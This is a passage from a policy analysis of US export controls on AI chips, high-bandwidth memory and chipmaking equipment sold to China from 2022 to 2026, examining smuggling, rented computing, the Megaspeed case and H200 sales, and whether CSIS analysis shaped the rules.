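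Allen told The Wire China that the change "effectively blocks Dutch sales" of immersion machines, which overstates its effect. BIS required a license only if the machine was going to a factory that makes advanced chips, and it did not apply the new standard if the exporting country had its own export controls on the machine. A Chinese factory making 28 nm chips could still buy the less advanced models.

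That exception mattered because, as Allen had reported in October, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was buying machines for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. Other industry sources told Allen this was false, but if it was true, a rule that relied on a factory's stated purpose would be easy to evade.

Allen was more cautious about the likely effect, saying the change would not shut SMIC's existing factory but would make it harder for the company to multiply its 7 nm output. SMIC also had time to prepare. Dutch companies had until January 1, 2024, to complete deliveries their government had already licensed, and T.P. Huang, an independent analyst, expected SMIC to have enough immersion machines by the end of 2023 for more than 50,000 FinFET wafers a month.

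### Did the center's criticism shape the update?

Allen's paper came out shortly before the update. It mentions events as late as September 18, and BIS issued hundreds of pages of new rules on October 17. BIS says it had been revising the chip limits with its advisory committees since the 2022 rule appeared, and it had received 43 public comments covering 78 topics. A paper published in October 2023 is very unlikely to have changed the formulas.

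The paper did not ask for the main changes to the chip limits. Allen noted that the A800 and H800 were selling well, but he expected their slow connections to become a greater handicap over time. He warned that if Washington weakened Nvidia's chips too much, Chinese companies would rationally choose chips from Huawei or Cambricon instead. BIS then limited Nvidia to chips with less than half the A100's processing power, while iFlytek was claiming that Huawei had matched the A100. This made the switch to Chinese chips that Allen feared more likely.

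In his October 2022 paper, he had not warned that a company could avoid the rule by slowing the connection. He explained the problem clearly in December 2023, after BIS had fixed it.

His criticism of the equipment controls matches the October 2023 changes more closely. He wrote that the restrictions based on a factory's purpose had loopholes that BIS needed to close, and that SMIC could expand beyond 50,000 wafers a month because the Dutch rule covered only the best machines. BIS then restricted more equipment, including some machines the Dutch rule had left out. But he had not proposed the zero-percent rule, and officials were already planning annual revisions.

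The update did not address several of his other recommendations, such as wider allied controls and more money for intelligence and enforcement, which BIS could not order by regulation. The October paper helps explain why the first rule fell short, but the evidence does not show that it influenced the update.

### ChatGPT and the change in aims

BIS issued the original limits on October 7, 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. In his interview, Allen mistakenly placed the launch in October. When officials chose the limits, few people outside the field had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

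According to Allen, the 2022 limits froze chip sales to China at the level of the best technology of about early 2020. He reminded the interviewer that his title had referred to China's access to "the future of AI", not to "crushing China immediately in AI". The chip limits were not meant to have an immediate effect, but the equipment controls always were, as Allen said in the same interview.

Allen gave two possible reasons why the government now seemed to want faster results. First, the original limits may have been poorly suited to the original goal. Some officials may have wanted all along for China to miss the large language model boom, then found that the A800 and H800 let it take part. Second, ChatGPT may have changed the goal. Officials may have thought they had years to slow China down, then realized that the critical moment for AI was much closer.

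The evidence suggests that BIS was repairing the original policy. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as explaining that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". BIS also kept the limit of 4,800, which the A800 and H800 had always exceeded. They had escaped the controls only because of the connection-speed condition. The NSC team also believed before ChatGPT's release that early gaps in computing power would compound.

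The notification range is harder to explain as a fix to the 2022 rules, because it covered chips with as little as half the old limit, including some less advanced than anything BIS had tried to restrict in 2022. ChatGPT may have made officials more willing to go that far, but Allen offered that suggestion as a guess, and BIS did not give it as a reason.

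## The December 2024 controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools

The October 2023 limits did not cover memory, so Huawei could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad for its own AI chips. On December 2, 2024, about seven weeks before Biden left office, BIS moved to cut off those purchases. The same package covered chipmaking tools and added 140 organizations to the Entity List.

### Why memory became a chokepoint

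A processor that can handle 3,000 gigabytes of data a second but receives only 300 from its memory is idle 90 percent of the time. Developers who pay tens of thousands of dollars for an AI chip need memory fast enough to keep it busy. In CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher put ordinary memory at 25 gigabytes per second and modern high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 3,350.

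In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 percent of the HBM market, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent. Chinese companies had not yet mastered HBM2E, the version in Huawei's best AI processors. So a Chinese company could design a good processor, have SMIC manufacture it, and still be unable to build a competitive AI chip.

Samsung had a strong reason to keep selling to China. On the day the rules appeared, Allen discussed them on the ChinaTalk podcast with its host, Jordan Schneider, and Dylan Patel, chief executive of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In the conversation, which Schneider published as *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Patel said that Samsung's HBM was not good enough for Nvidia's best products, and that China bought about 30 percent of what Samsung sold, most of which went into Huawei's chips. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to stop these sales. The rule applied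 because Samsung and SK Hynix make all their memory with American equipment.

### The limit on memory

In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, published on December 11, Allen sorted more than 200 pages of rules into eight actions. The first was the control on HBM, which uses a new measure:

**Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory stack or package in square millimeters**

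Allen gave the limit on memory bandwidth density as 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter and wrote that Chinese customers could still buy the older HBM2, provided they did not use it for AI. The legal text, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), sets the limit at 2, which BIS said every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The 3.3 figure is the ceiling for a license exception, which BIS described as a way for American and allied companies to send memory to packaging plants that such companies own and run, even in China, if they keep track of it.

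Officials had told CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 into China under strict checks, and they may have had this exception in mind. The exception is much narrower than permission to sell to Chinese customers, so the rule restricted Huawei more than Allen suggests.

BIS did not apply the new limit to memory already joined to a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20. Allen pointed out that the rule would help Nvidia against its Chinese competitors, which could no longer buy the memory Nvidia used. He thought cutting China off from HBM would be "a devastating blow" to its AI ambitions, but he doubted that BIS could prevent large-scale smuggling.

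### Equipment, software and foreign factories

As it had done with processors in 2022, BIS also restricted the machines China would need to make its own chips. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), announced new controls on 24 types of equipment, including tools for etching, deposition, lithography, inspection and cleaning, and on three types of software. Some of this software lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips.

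The second and third actions Allen describes follow the division BIS had used since 2022, between machines that need a license for export to anywhere in China and machines that need one only for certain buyers or purposes. BIS added to the countrywide list advanced tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections through the layers of an HBM stack. Allen thought this would hinder Chinese memory makers but noted that they had already bought much of what they needed. BIS also restricted more of the machines that factories use for both old and new chips, to make multi-patterning harder, because SMIC relied on that technique for its 7 nm chips. Officials told Allen that these restrictions would have the most effect once allies adopted them.

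The fourth action, two new foreign direct product rules, extended American authority the furthest. One covers advanced machines going anywhere in China. The other covers a longer list of machines when certain companies on the Entity List are involved. Both can apply to a foreign machine just because it contains one chip made with American tools. BIS presumes that any chip was made this way, so an exporter has to show otherwise before shipping.

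Allen called this "a remarkable expansion". In principle, it covers even Chinese machines containing Chinese chips, though he did not expect Washington to enforce it inside China. In practice, it targeted companies with something to lose in the United States. Allen also thought the new rules settled whether American controls covered machines that American toolmakers made abroad.

BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments could impose controls of their own. Allen counted the exemption as a fifth action and approved of it as a reward for cooperation. He also saw a benefit for the Dutch government. ASML had threatened early in 2024 to move operations abroad, but now had less reason to because American rules would cover its sales from other countries. South Korea was not on the list, and Allen thought its government might prefer that, since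 Beijing could then blame Washington for the lost sales.

Patel saw the exemption as a way around the rules, because Japan and the Netherlands would take months to match them. McGuire (2025), the former White House official who helped design the 2022 controls, made a similar criticism a year later in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said the extraterritorial controls had worked and urged Washington to suspend the exemptions until allies fully matched American restrictions.

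### The companies BIS named, and one it did not

BIS had also relied on exporters to find out what their customers were making. Allen's industry sources said SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had exploited this by using shell companies and partners to buy American equipment. The sixth action Allen described was a set of eight new "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before shipping. One applies when a factory that supposedly makes older chips orders a machine for advanced ones. Another applies when a bridge or similar link lets wafers move between an older factory and an advanced one, as at an SMIC site. Allen thought the flags would make it harder for a seller to claim ignorance, but found it "disheartening" that BIS had taken two years to add them.

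The seventh action added 140 entries to the Entity List. Most were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, and the rest included chip factories and investment firms. Allen asked why BIS needed to list companies if selling to them for advanced production was already illegal. He concluded that officials did not trust the existing controls to stop such sales. A list would also help the Dutch and Japanese governments, which had fewer staff to investigate buyers.

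CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, was not on the list, although it was one of two Chinese companies that Allen thought had a credible path to advanced HBM. Its output had grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a DigiTimes report he cited. Allen thought CXMT was left off because toolmakers did not want to lose such a large customer. He also mentioned an unconfirmed report that Japan had objected to listing the company. If Japan had kept supplying CXMT, a listing would have cost American companies sales without cutting off CXMT's supply.

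CXMT was still subject to the general controls on factories making advanced memory. Patel said it had avoided the 2022 limit of 18 nm by relabeling its 17 nm process as 18.5 nm. BIS replaced it with limits on the area of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter, so relabeling would no longer help a company that crossed either one. But suppliers would still have to judge what CXMT was making, even though BIS had just added 140 names to the Entity List partly because such judgments had proved unreliable.

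Allen criticized the eighth action most, a license exception for "restricted fabrication facilities". Only XMC was eligible, a subsidiary of YMTC and reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM. BIS put XMC on the Entity List as a significant risk, then let suppliers sell it equipment for older chips without a license. The suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation and confirm every year that XMC is not using the machines for advanced chips. Allen feared that XMC would buy the machines first and convert them to HBM production later, when enforcement would come too late.

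The exception did not cover the tools BIS considered essential for advanced chips, and XMC, which had not previously been on the list, now faced tighter rules. Allen accepted this but thought BIS had retreated from its approach of December 2022, when it imposed a broad restriction on YMTC.

### Too late?

Schneider gave the package a grade of C+ on ChinaTalk. Allen called it a "mixed picture", stronger than the 2023 update but weakened by its timing and omissions. He said that a court presumes a suspected spy innocent until prosecutors prove their case, but an employer can withdraw the suspect's security clearance on suspicion, before the damage occurs. BIS treated Huawei's factories as a court would, waiting for evidence that they made advanced chips. Patel explained that this fails because a factory buys its equipment long before it sells its first chip.

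BIS defended the complexity of the rules, saying it had designed them to affect advanced production without seriously disrupting commercial supply chains, and that narrow controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones. Allen accepted that officials had to negotiate with other agencies, industry and allied governments. But he objected that they could manage only one major update a year, while Chinese buyers reacted in weeks.

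Memory is Allen's clearest example. In late July 2024, Reuters reported that new controls would probably cover HBM. By early August, Chinese companies were stockpiling it on a large scale. CXMT had reportedly begun buying HBM production equipment in February, soon after American commentators suggested that memory would be the next target. BIS then gave exporters until December 31 to comply with the new HBM limits. Allen did not say how much memory Chinese companies had stored, so it is hard to estimate how long the stockpile could supply Huawei.

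The evidence on equipment is better. Patel said China's share of the leading toolmakers' sales rose from about 30 percent when BIS issued the 2022 rule to the high 40s, reaching 49 percent at some companies. Allen thought Chinese factories had bought enough for three to five years. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and of ASM International, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought. A Lam Research executive described similar "inventory stocking" in August.

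BIS did little about machines already in China. It specified that moving a tool from a Chinese warehouse to the factory that had always been its intended user did not count as a new transfer, so the move needed no license under the new product rules.

### The dispute over lost sales

Toolmakers had long warned that controls would reduce their sales and therefore their research funding. In *Appendix Freeze in Place* (October 2022), the consulting firm Rhodium Group estimated the loss by assuming that American companies would lose Chinese sales in proportion to the share of China's chip capacity at 22 nm or below. Rhodium called the method very schematic. It did not account for a surge in orders from factories making older chips, or for factories falsely claiming to make them.

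Allen tested the industry's claim in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which CSIS published with RAND Corporation funding the week before the December rules. He used the financial reports of the six largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. The three American companies' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are estimates.

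He then subtracted services and unrelated products from the American companies' Chinese revenue and compared the remaining equipment sales with official data on equipment shipped to China from the United States. The ratio of sales to exports was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020, 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024. It was so high by 2024 because the companies were supplying much of the equipment from plants abroad.

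Applying these ratios to the export figures from the Congressional Research Service gives a rough idea of total sales:

- 2021: $6.8 billion × 1.6 ≈ $10.9 billion
- 2024: $4.2 billion × 3.1 ≈ $13.0 billion

The two sources may not count exactly the same goods, but the difference is large enough to suggest that American toolmakers' Chinese sales rose while exports from the United States fell. Some of the loss therefore fell on American factory workers rather than shareholders. Allen saw the shift as a drawback of controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States, and the December rules addressed it directly.

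Allen also argued that controls changed where companies bought advanced machines without reducing how many they bought. If a phone maker needs a certain number of chips, some factory has to buy the tools to make them, whether it is in China or Taiwan. He quoted ASML's chief financial officer, who said the company forecast its sales from worldwide demand for wafers, not from demand in any one country.

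This argument applies better to ASML than to the American companies. ASML has a near-monopoly in advanced lithography, so a factory in Taiwan has to buy from it, but a factory choosing an etching machine can buy from Lam or from Tokyo Electron. Controls can also reduce American companies' sales of older equipment if Chinese buyers no longer trust them as suppliers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by the center's colleagues in the economics program, made this point about lost trust and said that Chinese factories were redesigning their production lines to avoid American tools. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found affected American companies had fewer dealings even with Chinese firms that the controls did not target.

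Allen's own explanation for the strong sales also makes them weaker evidence. If Chinese factories were buying early because they feared new controls, some of the revenue up to 2024 came from purchases they would otherwise have made later. Allen made this point on ChinaTalk and predicted that Chinese purchases would fall within a year or two. Patel expected the buying to last longer.

Allen's data on Chinese toolmakers bear on whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. He found that these companies supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023, though he noted that the research firm Bernstein put the figure at 15 percent. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after 2022, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. These figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts.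 Allen said the data were consistent with his view that controls had not caused the boom but could not prove it.

### Sales figures to 2026

Later figures do not show a collapse in the American companies' business. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026), Lam's worldwide revenue grew 28.4 percent in 2025, the fastest of the toolmakers it compared. This fits Allen's argument that demand would move elsewhere, but a worldwide boom in AI chips would have raised Lam's sales with or without the controls.

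Dataquest India's *China turns U.S. sanctions into an equipment boom* reported that Applied Materials expected new restrictions to cost it about $600 million in its 2026 financial year. The expected loss came from the September 2025 ownership rule, not the December 2024 package. BIS suspended the ownership rule in November 2025, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

Chinese toolmakers also gained market share. 24/7 Wall St. puts their share of the world market at 1.2 percent in 2021, 5.6 percent in 2024 and 6.5 percent in 2025. Its $41.4 billion total for that market looks too low, so these shares are rough. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts their share of the Chinese market at 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Allen's 9.6 percent for 2023 may use a different definition, so these figures can't simply be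 read as one series. Still, American companies are more likely to lose Chinese sales of older equipment to these competitors than the figures up to 2024 suggested.

### Where the provisions came from

The rule on foreign-made equipment is the closest match to the center's earlier writing. In October 2023, Allen noted that the 2020 restrictions on SMIC missed machines that American companies made in Singapore and Malaysia. His November 2024 study made the point in detail, but officials could hardly have added two new product rules to a 200-page package within days of reading it. The gap was also public before he wrote about it. In 2020, KLA's chief executive told investors he expected new American restrictions to cover the tools KLA made in California, and named Israel and Singapore as its other manufacturing sites.

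Others had also raised the remaining provisions first. Allen credited unnamed American commentators with identifying HBM as the next target early in 2024. SemiAnalysis had written about the bridge between SMIC's factories before BIS added its warning about connected buildings. BIS said that companies commenting on its 2023 rules had asked it to name the factories making advanced chips, so those companies are the best-documented source for the Entity List part of the package.

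In the December 11 report, Allen mainly advised making controls faster, simpler and more frequent. BIS amended the package in January 2025, about six weeks after issuing it. According to Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the new rule responded to public requests for clearer procedures on checking chip orders.

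## Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing

Controls on chips, memory and machines achieve little if the goods reach China another way. Allen's October 2022 paper for CSIS identified six gaps, two of which concerned this problem: purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad, and BIS's lack of money and staff. BIS dealt with the purchases about a year later, but took four years to restrict a method the paper did not mention, in which Chinese companies rent chips located abroad over the internet.

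### Four ways to get a restricted chip

A shell company can order goods in its own name and pass them to a buyer who could not have obtained a license. Allen wrote that Chinese organizations could switch to a new shell company in days or weeks, far faster than BIS could update the Entity List. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the AI company SenseTime, which was on that list, was accused of buying banned components through intermediaries.

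Resale through a third country is harder for American officials to see. Until November 2026, a distributor in Malaysia could in practice import advanced AI chips without a license. Sending them on to China without a license broke American law, but the American seller had already made a lawful sale and might not know about the second shipment.

Allen worried most about Chinese companies with their own data centers abroad. He warned that several Chinese cloud companies could buy 10 percent more AI chips than they needed at dozens of large foreign sites, then smuggle the surplus home. This would be hard to detect because the data centers and most of the purchases would be genuine. The scheme was possible because the 2022 rule covered an American company's data center in China but not a Chinese company's data center in, for example, India. No American export control at the time depended on the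 country of a company's owners.

Renting chips avoids the need to smuggle them. Engineers in Beijing can send their data and programs to a data center in Malaysia, train a model there, and download the result without moving the chips. BIS had long advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The AI company iFlytek, also on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

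According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of the most advanced American AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. The article attributes this mainly to data centers built to sell computing power to China, reasoning that few companies would risk smuggling a chip they could apparently rent legally. It assumes that some chips also went on to China. Import figures cannot show how many chips took each route.

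### A small agency with a large job

Allen thought the controls would encourage evasion because they cost China and Russia tens of billions of dollars. Anyone who got around them could earn a great deal, and he expected both countries to spend much more on trying. BIS's budget had grown by 2022, but he wrote that most of the increase paid for unrelated new duties, such as policing imports of technology from companies like Huawei and regulating exports of small firearms. He wanted a larger BIS, and he wanted the White House to make clear to the heads of the intelligence agencies that helping it was part of their job.

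He returned to the subject in 2024 in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, a year after asking for another $44.6 million annually. BIS then had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to enforce controls on every American product with both civilian and military uses, including those that might reach Russia, Iran or North Korea. The increase he had requested was more than a fifth of that budget.

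In 2024, Allen proposed more skilled staff, more enforcement agents, and better technology, especially for analyzing data. He also cited declassified documents showing that the Central Intelligence Agency had helped enforce export controls during the Cold War, with what he called solid results. He thought the government had let that ability decline. Better software could help BIS spot a new company that suddenly orders thousands of chips, but checking that the chips are still in the company's warehouse requires an inspection in person.

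There is no reliable count of smuggled chips, only partial figures for their value. Allen cited reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had each handled transactions worth more than $100 million, for a total of at least $800 million, or four times BIS's annual budget. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would buy about 27,000 chips. The true number could be lower, because smugglers charge more and servers contain other expensive parts.

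By November 2026 the known cases were larger. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The charges cover only the alleged smuggling that investigators found.

The departments also claimed that Commerce's penalties for export violations had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. Penalties are a better measure of enforcement than a budget is, but a few big settlements can account for much of such an increase. One such settlement, with Cadence, concerned sales that ended in 2021.

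### The headquarters test and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the ownership gap in its October 2023 update, which took effect on November 17. Since then, a seller has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier therefore needs a license to send these chips to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as it does to send them to the parent in China.

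The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, extending the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for favored buyers. It also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some of the most capable models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious users while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and large groups of chips. A worldwide requirement appealed as a way to curb smuggling because it would leave resellers no large market where they could buy freely.

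Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the diffusion rule. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would burden companies, stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries. But BIS left the text in its regulations. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that in January 2025 BIS had moved part of the headquarters test into the section containing the rule's worldwide requirement. An exporter reading the May announcement could easily conclude that BIS had suspended the test too.

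BIS took a year to correct this. On May 31, 2026, it issued guidance confirming that the headquarters test had applied continuously since November 2023. Lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that this was a clarification rather than a new restriction, but the Chinese government criticized it. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* adds that BIS let genuine data center operators who followed its rules keep using, storing and servicing the chips they had.

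BIS suspended the September 2025 rule on companies owned by listed organizations for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. The headquarters test already covers a listed Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries when they buy advanced AI chips, so the suspended rule would matter more for the many other goods that BIS restricts only because the buyer is on the list.

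### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS (2026) announced its rule on rented computing on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. The legal text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order required the change.

BIS regulates rented computing by controlling the chips that provide it. An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center in any country if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If a data center starts serving such a customer after the chips arrive, its operator needs the license. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license or face restrictions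 on future exports.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance, the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. Using the scores of two older Nvidia chips:

- H800: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips
- A100: 12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,404 chips

A Chinese university could therefore rent a few hundred H800s without triggering the rule, but a company training a leading model, which takes thousands of chips, could not. BIS adds together the capacity of data centers that share computing resources or workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing one customer's work among several of its own buildings. A customer that rents from several unconnected operators, each below the threshold, may be harder to catch.

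BIS also tried to stop sellers from avoiding responsibility by not asking questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Sellers must ask whether a data center's customers have Chinese owners and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers access through an intermediary and use of the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

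The rule has two large gaps. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. But an online retailer can use the same chips to train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its customer is running. BIS will also consider applications case by case instead of presuming denial, so the administration is free to approve many of them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers a scenario in which Trump channels Chinese demand through the big American cloud companies.

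The more important change for smuggling is a new license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says exports to the United Arab Emirates also require a license, except for preapproved companies. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

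The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese designer to use a foreign company as cover when ordering chips from a foundry. Foundries must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. For designers it has not approved, BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption. Holland & Knight expects this to disrupt designers in Israel immediately, though Israel was not the target.

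Finally, BIS formally removed the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights, and the validated end-user program for foreign data centers.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The 2018 law behind the controls lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but it is doubtful that it also lets BIS regulate services. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS that power explicitly. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export.

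WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. A company challenging the rule could use this against BIS. BIS can answer that it is regulating the use of American chips, as it has for years in other cases, and that the rule covers rented computing only because those chips provide it.

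BIS has weakened this answer by taking the position that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. On this reading, a seller who sent chips to Malaysia for a Chinese customer's remote use had sent them "for an entity" in China. This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice about computing services. BIS also wrote of "new controls" in the November rule and gave existing providers 90 days to apply, which would be odd if renting had already been illegal for three years. If a court accepted BIS's position, operators who had relied on the old advice could be liable for past business.

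### Megaspeed

Eight days after announcing the rule, BIS filed an order adding seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and related companies in the region. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing products to unauthorized users. BIS will review license applications for all seven with a presumption of denial. The order does not name the products or the suspected recipients, and it cites a risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof.

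According to a joint statement from Commerce and Justice, Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took the lead on a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges.

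BIS took about 17 months after the inspection to list the company. The delay fits Allen's complaint that the Entity List moves much more slowly than the companies it is meant to stop, though the criminal investigation may explain some of it. Nvidia had also stopped supplying the company long before it was listed.

Malaysia's investment authority is also advising data centers not to host or serve the seven companies, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. This requirement gives Malaysian customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment, which an American rule does not.

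### From a warning to a rule

The headquarters test of 2023 is the control Allen is most likely to have influenced. He had pointed out that no control depended on ownership, and a year later BIS adopted one that did. The test went beyond his concern about smuggling, since it also stops the purchase itself. But he had not proposed this remedy, and officials were already planning to revise the controls annually. His influence is possible but undocumented, and none of the officials who have described the policy credits him with the test.

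The case that CSIS influenced the November 2026 rule is much weaker. The rule's main provision concerns renting chips, whereas Allen's 2022 paper assumed that Chinese companies would need to bring them into China. CSIS later reported on iFlytek's use of rented chips, but that was not a proposal to restrict renting. The licenses for Southeast Asia do address the kind of smuggling Allen described, but by 2026 officials had their own evidence of it, including an investigation of Megaspeed that had been open for two years.

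Others also deserve more credit for the rule. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, an unusual statement that WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. In 2021 and 2022, the Treasury had been the most open opponent of strict chip controls. The House had also voted for similar restrictions ten months before the rule came out.

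CSIS published its analysis of the rule on November 18, three days after the announcement. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) considers what the rule means for industry and for competition with China. Kevin Kurland's byline does not include a CSIS program, so it isn't enough to attribute the piece to the Wadhwani center. Allen had left CSIS by then, and Mehta, the center's director, is not the credited author.

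Allen himself asked for a larger BIS for years, but with poor results during that time. In 2024, two years after his first request, he still called the bureau's funding "grossly inadequate". The November rule adds to BIS's work by requiring it to handle license applications from five more countries and from data centers around the world. It leaves much of the checking to exporters and data center operators, who would lose business if they found a Chinese customer.

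## Selling Nvidia chips to China and the dispute over whether controls work

While BIS tried to keep smuggled chips out of China, the Trump administration was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell there legally. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and announced in December that it would allow the much more powerful H200. Nvidia had long argued that Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, and that the extra sales will help Huawei catch up. Allen had accepted part of this reasoning in 2022, but by 2025 he argued that China would try to replace American suppliers whatever Washington let them sell. Several of his CSIS colleagues thought controls could delay China only briefly.

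### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia reportedly shipped 1 million H20s to China in 2024, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which Allen published in March 2025. A month later the administration began requiring a license for the chip. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to *Are US export controls really about containing China*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

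Nvidia did not regain its Chinese business after it was allowed to sell the H20 again. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that by the time Trump announced the H200 decision, Nvidia had lost its entire share of a market it had dominated three years earlier. Officials seem to have concluded that broad bans were speeding up Chinese chip development and that H200 sales would slow it. They would still withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to keep the American lead.

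Under the January 2026 rule, BIS stopped presuming it would deny applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, and began considering each application separately. The rule required tests, capped exports at half of American sales, and barred exports that would reduce the production capacity available to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The US government takes its 25 percent as an import tariff, so the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This detour made the Chinese government worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

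Members of both parties in Congress objected to the sales. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act, introduced by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast. According to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), the bill would give each chamber 30 days to review and possibly block a license. BIS would also have to refuse licenses for any chip more powerful than the H200.

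### How many H200s reached China

Chinese technology companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. In January the Chinese government agreed to let in several hundred thousand, but the companies later held back after receiving official guidance. By May, Washington had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any.

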